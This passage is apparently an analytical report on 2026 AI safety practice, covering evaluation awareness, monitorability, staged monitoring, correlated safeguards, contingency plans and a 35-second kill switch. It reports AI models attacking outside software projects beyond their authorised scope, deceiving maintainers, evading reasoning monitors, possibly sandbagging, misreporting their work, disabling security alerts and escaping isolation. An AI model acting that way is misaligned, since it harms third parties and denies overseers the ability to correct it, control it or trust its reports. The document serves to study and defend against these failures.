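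Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. If a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model passes the test 90% of the time while an aligned one always passes, then one pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 4.5% and ten independent passes lower it to 1.8%. But if a misaligned model passes because it recognises that kind of test, it will pass all ten for the same reason, and the chance of misalignment stays close to 4.5%.

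A failed test also needs interpretation, because a sound model may misunderstand unclear instructions. If sound models fail a test 10% of the time and misaligned models fail it 50% of the time, a failure raises the chance that a model is misaligned from 5% to about 21%. That justifies more safeguards in risky uses but is far from proof of misalignment.

### How often models recognise a test

*q* depends largely on evaluation awareness, because a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Apollo Research, the outside evaluator, spent three days testing a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), while Sol had done so in 36% (36 of 100).

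In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, given this awareness and the short testing period.

Apollo had met the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to that model's system card, Apollo found no glaring misalignment in early versions but saw a lot of evaluation awareness. Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Withholding the assessment was the right response to a test with a high *q*, and more useful than a clean result that readers would probably have taken as reassurance.

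More realistic tests make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, but some still do. In OpenAI's simulation of past programming work, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from a pair, the model chose the simulated Astra record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

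These rates count only awareness that the models wrote down, so the true rates may be higher, particularly for a model that writes less of its reasoning. But a model that notices a test may still behave as it otherwise would. When OpenAI compared the tasks in which neither model showed written signs of awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Written awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though unwritten awareness could explain part of it.

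Developers also need to know whether a model recognises tests at random or consistently recognises certain kinds. Repeated testing would soon expose a misaligned model that had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test. But one that always recognised artificial hacking exercises would pass them however often they were run, even if it didn't recognise tests based on office work. Developers should therefore report test awareness separately for each kind of test, and give little weight to passes on the kinds a model often recognises.

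### Conflicting evidence on GPT-6 Astra

Two tests of Astra in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In OpenAI's test, models worked on the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI planted a second way to get the answer in surrounding systems that the models were not authorized to attack. Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked them.

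*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that the real target uses. The researchers gave each model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They recorded whether the model attacked outside software projects without being asked. The exercise was simulated, so no real project was at risk.

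Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Two services planted beside the exercise | Outside software projects |
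| Boundary | Implied by the task | A list of networks the model could attack |
| Situation | Very hard or impossible problems | Hard problems after a record of failed attempts |
| Blocking by cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| Sol | About 55% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The safeguards cannot explain the contradiction, since neither test allowed them to block the model. Astra may have learned to avoid particular kinds of misbehaviour without becoming more trustworthy in general. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argued this when OpenAI published its results. According to Transformer, he thought the fall from high rates to almost zero suggested "whack-a-mole" with specific problems.

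OpenAI replies that it did not build training exercises to target this test or reproduce the breach, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This reasonably answers the charge that it trained on the test. But Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to a related situation. When AISI chose a different forbidden target, Astra did worse than Sol.

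Earlier results also suggest that one kind of misbehaviour is a poor predictor of another. In a separate AISI study of cheating in hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Yet only Sol completed any supply-chain attacks in the later test, a difference that a single alignment score would hide.

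Part of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect a difference in ability. Many runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step, so a less capable model could have been just as willing to attack but unable to finish in time. If so, Sol's results would understate its willingness to attack, but Astra would be no safer.

Unclear instructions also contributed to Astra's out-of-bounds actions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then took unauthorised action against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply was an automatic message telling Astra to use its best judgement, which it treated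 as permission in 44% of runs.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have attacked because it noticed that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it is right about this, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But models can be wrong about this. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds. The explanation is therefore not a safe reason to discount the result, since a model that is careless in what it believes is a simulation can damage a real system by mistake.

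The other reason is that the rate did not fall as the simulation improved. An early version of AISI's test found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The researchers then corrected many of the simulation's mistakes, and the rate in the later version was 29%. The comparison is weak because they may have changed other things too, but the rate would probably have fallen if Astra attacked only because the simulation was crude.

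There is also a little evidence from real systems. In July 2026, agents with live internet access in an AISI hacking exercise took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to Sol. Both of Sol's were in the same run, so it went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. With so few runs, its true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 15%, which includes the 6.3% from the simulation. The two studies counted somewhat different behaviour, but the real incident gives no reason to dismiss the simulated result.

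### What each result should change

OpenAI's test is a reason to prefer Astra to Sol for similar exercises, but it doesn't justify weakening the isolation around those exercises, because OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services and a narrow kind of task. The company expanded its discussion of such limits six days after the release.

AISI's result should mainly affect operators who let Astra work alone for long periods on security tasks. They should cut off any internet access the task does not need and state that anything not listed as allowed is forbidden. They should also change the automatic reply so that it refuses requests to go beyond the list. These measures take little effort, and operators can adopt them without deciding whether Astra is misaligned. Operators also need limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation, because in four runs Astra still acted against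 outside targets after AISI clarified its instructions.

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces are more relevant to office work. The models received ambiguous instructions and had opportunities to cause damage, such as making an unauthorised payment. Without special instructions, Astra produced a bad outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. When the models had a policy on when to ask the user first, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. A company choosing between them for office work should choose Astra but still require a person to approve payments.

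A decision on general release depends on how often the safeguards would stop an attack that Astra started, which neither hacking test measured. Souly and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI's cyber safeguards would have blocked much of what they saw. If the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, the difference between Astra and Sol would matter much less than if they stopped half. Before deciding, the developer should test the safeguards, because more evidence about Astra's inclinations would probably change the decision less.

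### When a model's reasoning reveals less

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning or actions whether the model has misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a fall in Astra's monitorability among the most important facts about the launch.

Astra often writes less than Sol and leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. According to Transformer, AISI found that Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning, including problems that take a human expert about half an hour. If a harmful action needs no written reasoning, the monitor can check only the action itself.

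Astra is also better at controlling how its reasoning looks. OpenAI gave models ordinary problems with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Avoiding a word on request is harmless, but a model would need the same skill to hide a plan from people reading its reasoning.

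OpenAI then told models to complete a programming task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. Astra almost never got past a very sensitive monitor that could also see its actions. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses did less well, and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which alerts the security team.

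Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor, so it shows Astra's ability to evade monitoring more than its tendency to do so. But OpenAI also reports some cases in which Astra tried to avoid monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol did not do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave traces.

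The practical response is to have monitors check actions as well as reasoning. This catches conspicuous harm, such as deleting data, but not a model that quietly does poor work. Nobody can tell from a model's actions alone whether it failed a safety test deliberately or lacked the skill. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Developers should therefore rely less on Astra to judge other models' safety, even if they are comfortable using it to write code.

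Lower monitorability also weakens some of the evidence that Astra behaves well. In the simulation of past programming work, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags and Astra's 34 would correspond to about 91 and 85 real cases, and most of Astra's advantage would disappear. The true difference in detection is probably smaller, because many of the flagged actions were visible without the reasoning. OpenAI could settle this by having people review a sample of the unflagged tasks.

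The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls it "exactly the scary combination" when a model misbehaves less often but can hide its actions better. A developer would detect less misbehaviour whether the model had improved or had become better at concealment.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and Astra did better than Sol on its alignment tests overall. Transformer called the release irresponsible because evaluation awareness puts those tests in doubt. The objection is strong for work inside OpenAI, where a misaligned model could affect its successors. It is weaker for customers' everyday tasks, where OpenAI has large samples of realistic work and most failures do limited damage.

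At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to hold back further scaling if monitorability fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that nobody outside the company could tell what that level was. The promise needs a named test and a score to work as a threshold. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, made this more urgent. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

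### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports Jain's explanation that OpenAI wants a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, which GPT-6.1 did better than earlier models, but that persistence can lead a model to go around a barrier it should respect.

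The decision fits the rule. OpenAI had seen the problem in tests, so it did not have to speculate about hidden motives. The model was highly capable, and users would have given it access to their files and accounts. Inaccurate reports would also have weakened an important safeguard, the user's ability to notice that something went wrong. Waiting did fairly little harm because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement between the two versions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived nearly two months later.

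The main objection is that outsiders cannot check the bar. Jain called it "extremely high" in remarks quoted by CBS News but gave no number. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of concerns about honest reporting. GPT-6.2 may report its work much more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness it rejected in September. OpenAI could settle this by publishing all three models' scores on the same test.

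Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 even though it rated the model's misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" for Opus 5. A higher rating does not necessarily make release a mistake. Risk depends on ability, access and safeguards as well as propensity, so it can rise for a more capable model that is no more inclined to misbehave. Anthropic also supported the "very low" rating for Opus 5 by comparing it with earlier models, and it cannot reuse that comparison when a new model is more capable than all earlier ones.

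The rating should affect the decision only if a rating of "low" would change which action is best. It probably would not for a model that answers questions or writes code under review, but even a small increase in risk could justify tighter limits on a model that works on Anthropic's own training systems with little supervision. A company could therefore reasonably release a model to customers and still restrict what it does in-house.

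Such ratings don't correspond to fixed levels of risk. "Low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or fifty times the risk, and those would call for different decisions. A company that rates its own models could also raise its rating one step with each release, and every increase would seem small. Anthropic could guard against both problems by attaching a range of probabilities to each rating and stating in advance which rating would stop a release.

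The two companies were also answering different questions. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 over faults that users would probably have met in ordinary work, and tests can measure such faults fairly well. A rating of misalignment risk also has to cover rare and serious behaviour that a model might show only when it believed it was unobserved. A clean test result gives the least assurance about that behaviour. A developer can be justified in acting on a modest fault in ordinary use while accepting some doubt about rare and serious behaviour, provided that the model's access is limited enough that such behaviour would do little harm.

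## How to choose between limiting release, monitoring and containment

Monitoring, containment and limits on release each interrupt harm at a different point, so a developer has to work out how the harm would happen before it can tell which to tighten.

### From a doubt to a measure

1. Describe how the harm would come about, from the first action to the people it would hurt.
2. Find a measure that interrupts this sequence whatever the answer to the open question turns out to be.
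3. Count what the measure costs, including the useful work it prevents.
4. Write down which doubts remain.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a model in training would attack outside computers if it got stuck on a task. Such an attack requires an internet connection, so the developer can prevent it by removing the connection, even without knowing whether the model would try. This takes engineering work and rules out training tasks that need the live web. The developer should then focus its testing on the remaining uncertainty, which is whether the isolation holds.

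Isolating a released model does almost nothing to stop a stranger from using its help to make a biological weapon, because the harm comes from what the person does with the answer. The developer can limit who uses the model for biology or block such answers. Some honest researchers will lose a useful tool, and the developer still won't know whether everyone it approved is honest. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* does not include isolating the model's own computers among the five practices it covers that developers use against this kind of danger, which are filtering the training data, training the model further, monitoring, controlling access and testing before release.

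The second step rules out some protections. For example, a developer that doubts whether its model is aligned cannot rely on alignment as the protection, because alignment would be missing in the case the developer is worried about.

| Open question | Measure it should change | Measure it can leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders get dangerous help from the model? | Limits on who can use it, and for what | Isolation of the training computers |
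| Does the model take forbidden actions in training? | Containment and monitoring of training runs | Limits on customers, who don't have the model yet |
| Can a model get out of its isolated computers? | Containment, with a pause for runs that use tools | Customers' access to earlier models |
| Would it quietly do poor work on safety research? | Which tasks staff give it, and who checks the results | Internet access |
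| Does it delete or send things by mistake in office work? | Its permissions, and approval by a person | Limits on who can use it |
| Does the monitor miss too much harmful activity? | Containment and the model's permissions | The number of people reading alerts |
| Could a thief copy the weights? | Security of the stored weights, and how many staff can reach them | Monitoring of customers' conversations |
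| Would harm build up slowly across many accounts? | The size of the release, and monitoring across accounts | Isolation of each user's session |

The last column matters because a worried company can easily spend its effort on a measure it already knows how to tighten. For example, hiring more people to read alerts cannot reveal activity that the monitor never flagged. Cutting off a model's internet access would not stop it from spoiling safety research, because staff would use its faulty results themselves.

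One unresolved question may require changing a measure that another does not affect. Astra's possible ability to carry out cyberattacks raised two worries, that criminals might use the model and that the model might take unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI notes that the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release. Limits on customers could therefore address only part of the problem.

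### How OpenAI's protections change between training and release

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it makes these choices. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company combines four layers of protection: alignment training, isolation and other security, programs that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. How much it relies on each layer varies by stage.

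| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet and OpenAI's Slack, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, blocking programs and monitoring |
| Release | The tools and data of many different customers | Alignment, blocking programs and later investigation of users |

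OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Research can also involve far larger groups of agents than customers use, such as the 10,000 OpenAI set to work on one mathematical problem. Training produces huge numbers of actions that no one looks at individually.

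Three barriers surround this work, according to 日本時事新聞. A sandbox restricts each model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models attack these barriers, and they have found weaknesses, including ways out of virtual machines that it had already strengthened. Developers should therefore assume that the barriers still have undiscovered weaknesses.

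Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept pace with what models can do and that developers cannot contain what they cannot see. The second claim is slightly too strong, since cutting off a model's network access restricts it whether or not anyone is watching. But without monitoring, a developer might not learn that the isolation had failed until someone outside the company complained.

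A model can't stay isolated once staff want it to work on real code and documents. Before giving it that access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it does. It also adds the programs it uses in public releases to block cyber and biological misuse. By default, staff who use Codex must also use Auto-Review, which checks potentially risky operations and refers them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models, looking especially for data leaving the company.

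After release, OpenAI also has to protect against users who want the model to do harm. It investigates suspicious activity across several accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show. It also reserves some of its models' strongest abilities for experts it has vetted, through Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. These programmes reduce the downside of limiting release, but defenders without access still lose useful help.

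This shift in emphasis makes sense overall, because a model that can reach nothing is of little use. It is least convincing for internal use, where the model gains access to the company's own systems while most of the evidence for its alignment comes from tests it may have recognised as such. Monitoring and the programs that block its actions therefore have to work even if the model is misaligned. A more cautious developer would widen the model's permissions in steps, perhaps starting with a copy of some of the code and leaving the infrastructure until last.

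OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions.

The Hugging Face breach shows why protections have to be active at the stage where the harm would occur. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), the breach began in internal tests, where OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Safeguards that applied only to customers would therefore not have stopped it, even if they were perfect.

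In August 2026, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim needs strong evidence because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the out-of-bounds actions in AISI's hacking exercise a month earlier, although a model may behave differently under its developer's own safeguards.

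Google's policy rightly requires safeguards for automated AI research before high-risk internal deployment, because a model could damage research even if it is never released to customers.

### What monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, though this varied widely between kinds of work. For a developer with a fixed supply of computing power, this overhead reduces the monitored work by about 17%, because 1 / 1.2 is 0.83. Over a year, a two-month halt would lose the same amount of work. Monitoring is still often the better choice because it provides protection all year, not just until work resumes. The estimate doesn't include the expense of paying people to respond to alerts.

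Staged review keeps the computing cost down by saving the most expensive checks for the most suspicious activity. OpenAI explained its system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and NDTV Profit describes four stages:

- Small programs look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
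- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence before alerting a person.

OpenAI sends activity from its frontier training runs and internal Codex use straight to the AI reviewer, skipping the first stage. For other work, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first stage clears. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the small programs can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

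An example shows why several stages help. Suppose a developer's models complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

If a person needs 15 minutes for each alert, the developer needs about 252 hours of review a day. At six hours of reviewing per shift, that takes 42 people every day, or about 59 employees working five-day weeks. Each reviewer would see a real case only about once a week, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The developer would need nearly as many reviewers if only one run a day were harmful, because almost all the work comes from false alerts.

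If an automated investigator checks the alerts first, keeping 95% of the true ones and dismissing 98% of the false ones, people receive about 29 alerts a day, of which eight or nine are real. Reviewing them takes about seven hours. The system then catches 85.5% of harmful runs instead of 90%, because any added filter can dismiss real cases. That reduction is probably worth accepting if the alternative is to rely on 59 tired reviewers.

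Containment can also reduce the amount of monitoring needed. If only 100,000 of the million runs need the tools that make serious harm possible, the developer can remove those tools from the other 900,000. It then has to monitor only the 100,000 for this harm, which cuts false alerts from 1,000 a day to about 100.

Random checks are useful mainly for measuring the monitor. In the example, the first stage passes about 999,000 runs a day, including one harmful run. A 5% sample would include a harmful run only once every 20 days on average, so it prevents very little harm. But if the next stage recognised every harmful run in the sample, the developer would find about five in 100 days. It could then estimate that the first stage had missed about 100 harmful runs and caught 900. With only five cases, the true catch rate could be from about 79% to 97%.

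These checks also add work. The sample contains about 50,000 runs a day, so a second stage that wrongly flagged 2% of them would create another 1,000 false alerts a day. Harm that no later stage recognises would not appear in the results.

If a developer uses monitoring during training to lower a model's reward when its reasoning reveals misbehaviour, the model may learn to hide the misbehaviour. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. This helps keep misbehaviour visible in the model's reasoning, but the developer has to correct the behaviour in some other way.

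For outside customers, OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the system supports it, OpenAI can pause the conversation and show the user what happened. This helps if the model is about to make a mistake the user does not want, but much less if the user asked for the harmful action. Doubts about misuse therefore still call for access limits, blocking and investigation.

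### When harm is faster than the response

A monitor prevents harm only if someone or something can act on the alert in time. Suppose that 4 of the 10 harmful runs in the example do their damage within five minutes, the other 6 take several hours, and people need at least 15 minutes to respond. The monitor still catches 9 of the 10 runs on average, but only 5.4 of those are slow enough to stop, so it prevents at most 54% of the harm.

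The Hugging Face breach was slow enough for an alert to help. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that no outsider has published a check of this result. OpenAI also already knew about the incident and may have improved its monitors with it in mind. ITPro reports that METR plans to assess monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. That assessment should provide better evidence.

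Automatic stops act faster than people. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the example, stopping a run at every first-stage alert would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs a day. That may be acceptable for research jobs that can be restarted, but much less so for customers who rely on a model for urgent work.

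Even 35 seconds is too long for an action that takes one second, such as deleting a database or sending a secret to a stranger. Better monitoring would help the developer find out sooner what went wrong, but it would not restore the database. For such actions, the developer should remove the permission or require approval beforehand. If neither is practical, the developer has to limit the model to uses where a mistake would do little damage.

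### Why two safeguards may be little better than one

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful runs and their failures are independent, they miss 1% together, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Independence means that the second safeguard is no more likely to miss a run just because the first one did. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

With 10 harmful runs a day, the consequences differ greatly.

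| Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses | Share of harmful runs that get past both | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | about 37 |
| 50% | 5% | about 183 |
| 100% | 10% | 365 |

In the last row, the second safeguard adds nothing, even though it catches 90% of harmful runs when tested alone. A safeguard that misses more harmful runs overall can be the better addition. For example, one that misses 20% of all harmful runs, and also 20% of those the first safeguard misses, lowers the combined miss rate to 2%. With the second safeguard in the middle row, which misses only 10% overall, the combined miss rate is 5%.

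Safeguards often fail together because they depend on the same thing. Two monitors that read a model's reasoning will both do badly if the model writes little of it down, and two barriers that rely on the same software may both fail if that software has a fault. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers after a model in training reached the internet in September 2026.

A model can also weaken a safeguard through the same mistake that the safeguard should catch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent thought this included notifications from the monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. It may not have meant any harm, but a mistake like this can let later harmful actions go unnoticed. Agents should therefore have no permission to change the systems that monitor them. The Indian Express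 reports that OpenAI's training guidelines also recommend keeping unalterable records of what agents did.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot show how often both miss the same harmful action. To measure that, a developer can plant, say, 300 harmful actions in an isolated environment and run both safeguards on all of them. When each misses 30, both will miss about 3 of the same actions if their failures are independent, but about 15 if they share half their misses. The test's value depends on which actions are planted. OpenAI has agents search for new ways a model might misbehave, partly to test whether its safeguards would still detect and contain that misbehavior. Such cases make a better test than examples the monitors have already seen, though some real failures may still be unlike anything the agents find.

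## How to write the contingency plan and decide who can stop

A contingency plan sets out what a developer will do if an open question gets a bad answer or no answer. The best time to write it is before the results arrive, when nobody knows whose project it will delay.

### The seven fields of a plan

Suppose a developer gives the same 400 office tasks to the last two checkpoints of a model, which are versions saved at different points in training. The earlier checkpoint exceeds its permissions in 2 tasks and the final one in 12. The developer had hoped to release the final checkpoint in three weeks. A plan for this invented case could look like this:

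| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | On any safety test, the two checkpoints differ by more than luck would produce once in 50 comparisons |
| Evidence required | 2,000 new runs of each checkpoint on unfamiliar tasks, with a person reading every violation |
| Action | Only the testing team may use the final checkpoint, and only on isolated computers |
| Deadline | Ten working days |
| Default if no answer comes | The final checkpoint stays isolated, and customers keep the model they have |
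| Person responsible | The head of safety or a named deputy, either of whom can stop all use alone |
| Condition for resuming | At most 12 violations in the 2,000 new runs, and approval from someone outside the training team |

If the two checkpoints were equally likely to exceed their permissions, luck would produce a gap this wide about 1.3% of the time, so the result meets the trigger. That doesn't prove the model has changed, because a developer that compares checkpoints on 40 tests could meet this trigger by luck in about 55% of its releases (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The first action therefore has to take little effort, and the developer needs the new runs to tell a real change from luck.

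The limit of 12 violations comes from the developer's standard, since 12 in 2,000 runs puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate just under 1%. A checkpoint with a true rate of 3% would produce about 60 violations and clearly fail. One with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about one time in five, so the developer should allow time in its schedule for some unnecessary delays.

The developer should release the earlier checkpoint only if it also meets the standard in the new runs, because its 2 violations in 400 tasks are compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%.

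A sudden improvement should trigger the plan too. If violations had fallen from 12 to 2, the model might have become more careful, or it might have learned to recognise the test. The people who read the records should look for signs that the model knew it was being tested before anyone accepts the better score.

Under this plan, one person can stop use of the model, but restarting it requires a second person's approval. Restarting has the stricter rule because a mistaken restart may do harm that nobody can undo, while a developer can usually reverse a needless stop within hours.

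### Rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. As OpenAI explained in August 2026, a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A simple calculation supports such a demanding standard. If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and letting a real breach continue does 100, pausing is better whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Staff who think an alert is only probably false have not met that standard. Warnings can come well before the harm, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, so requiring a decision on each serious alert is valuable.

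OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, so an hour could pass before the rule requires the teams to act. The rule does not pause anything automatically, so the teams have to act themselves.

In September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommend automatically pausing a training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This covers an alert that arrives while everyone is asleep, but it doesn't help when someone acknowledges the alert and then can't decide what to do. A safer rule would keep the countdown running until someone records a reason for dismissing the alert.

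The guidelines also call for several senior managers, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case before training begins. Each could veto the run. Suppose there are three reviewers, that each would reject 70% of unsafe runs and mistakenly reject 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe runs blocked | Safe runs blocked |
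|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 10% |
| Two of three must object | 78% | 3% |
| Any of three can veto | 97% | 27% |

If 5% of proposed runs are unsafe, giving each of three reviewers a veto is better than a majority vote when letting an unsafe run proceed is at least about 25 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That ratio is plausible for frontier training, but much less so for a small experiment that staff can easily stop. The advantage of vetoes also shrinks if all three reviewers rely on a safety case written by the training team, because they may all miss the same fault.

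Before a run is stopped, a misaligned model may have produced training data for another model or graded its answers. Stopping the run does not undo this, so the guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace such uses and, if necessary, reverse their effects. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer needs separate stop rules for internal use and release.

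OpenAI uses a system called Control Room to stop research models. Each research job needs an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once someone withdraws permission, the job gets no more output, even if a fault prevents its own program from shutting down. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's statement that this takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from temporarily stored permissions.

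An engineer or the automatic monitor can give the instruction. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that in serious enough cases the monitor does not have to wait for a person. If Control Room itself fails, OpenAI rejects all requests to its research models until the system works again. This is a good default, because anyone who disables the system also stops the work. But it gives impatient researchers a reason to run models outside the system, and OpenAI continuously checks its computers for this.

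According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a research program can keep running after Control Room cuts off its access to the model. If an agent had already started a harmful script, staff might also have to shut down the computer running it. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, and no independent body has published a check of the system.

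### The pause and restart of September 2026

In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot, although the company had meant it to have no live internet access. OpenAI's incident report dates this to September 20, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, which is almost certainly an error, because OpenAI also wrote that it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20.

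OpenAI's monitor detected the outside access after about 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run then continued for about two and a half hours until staff stopped it manually. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it.

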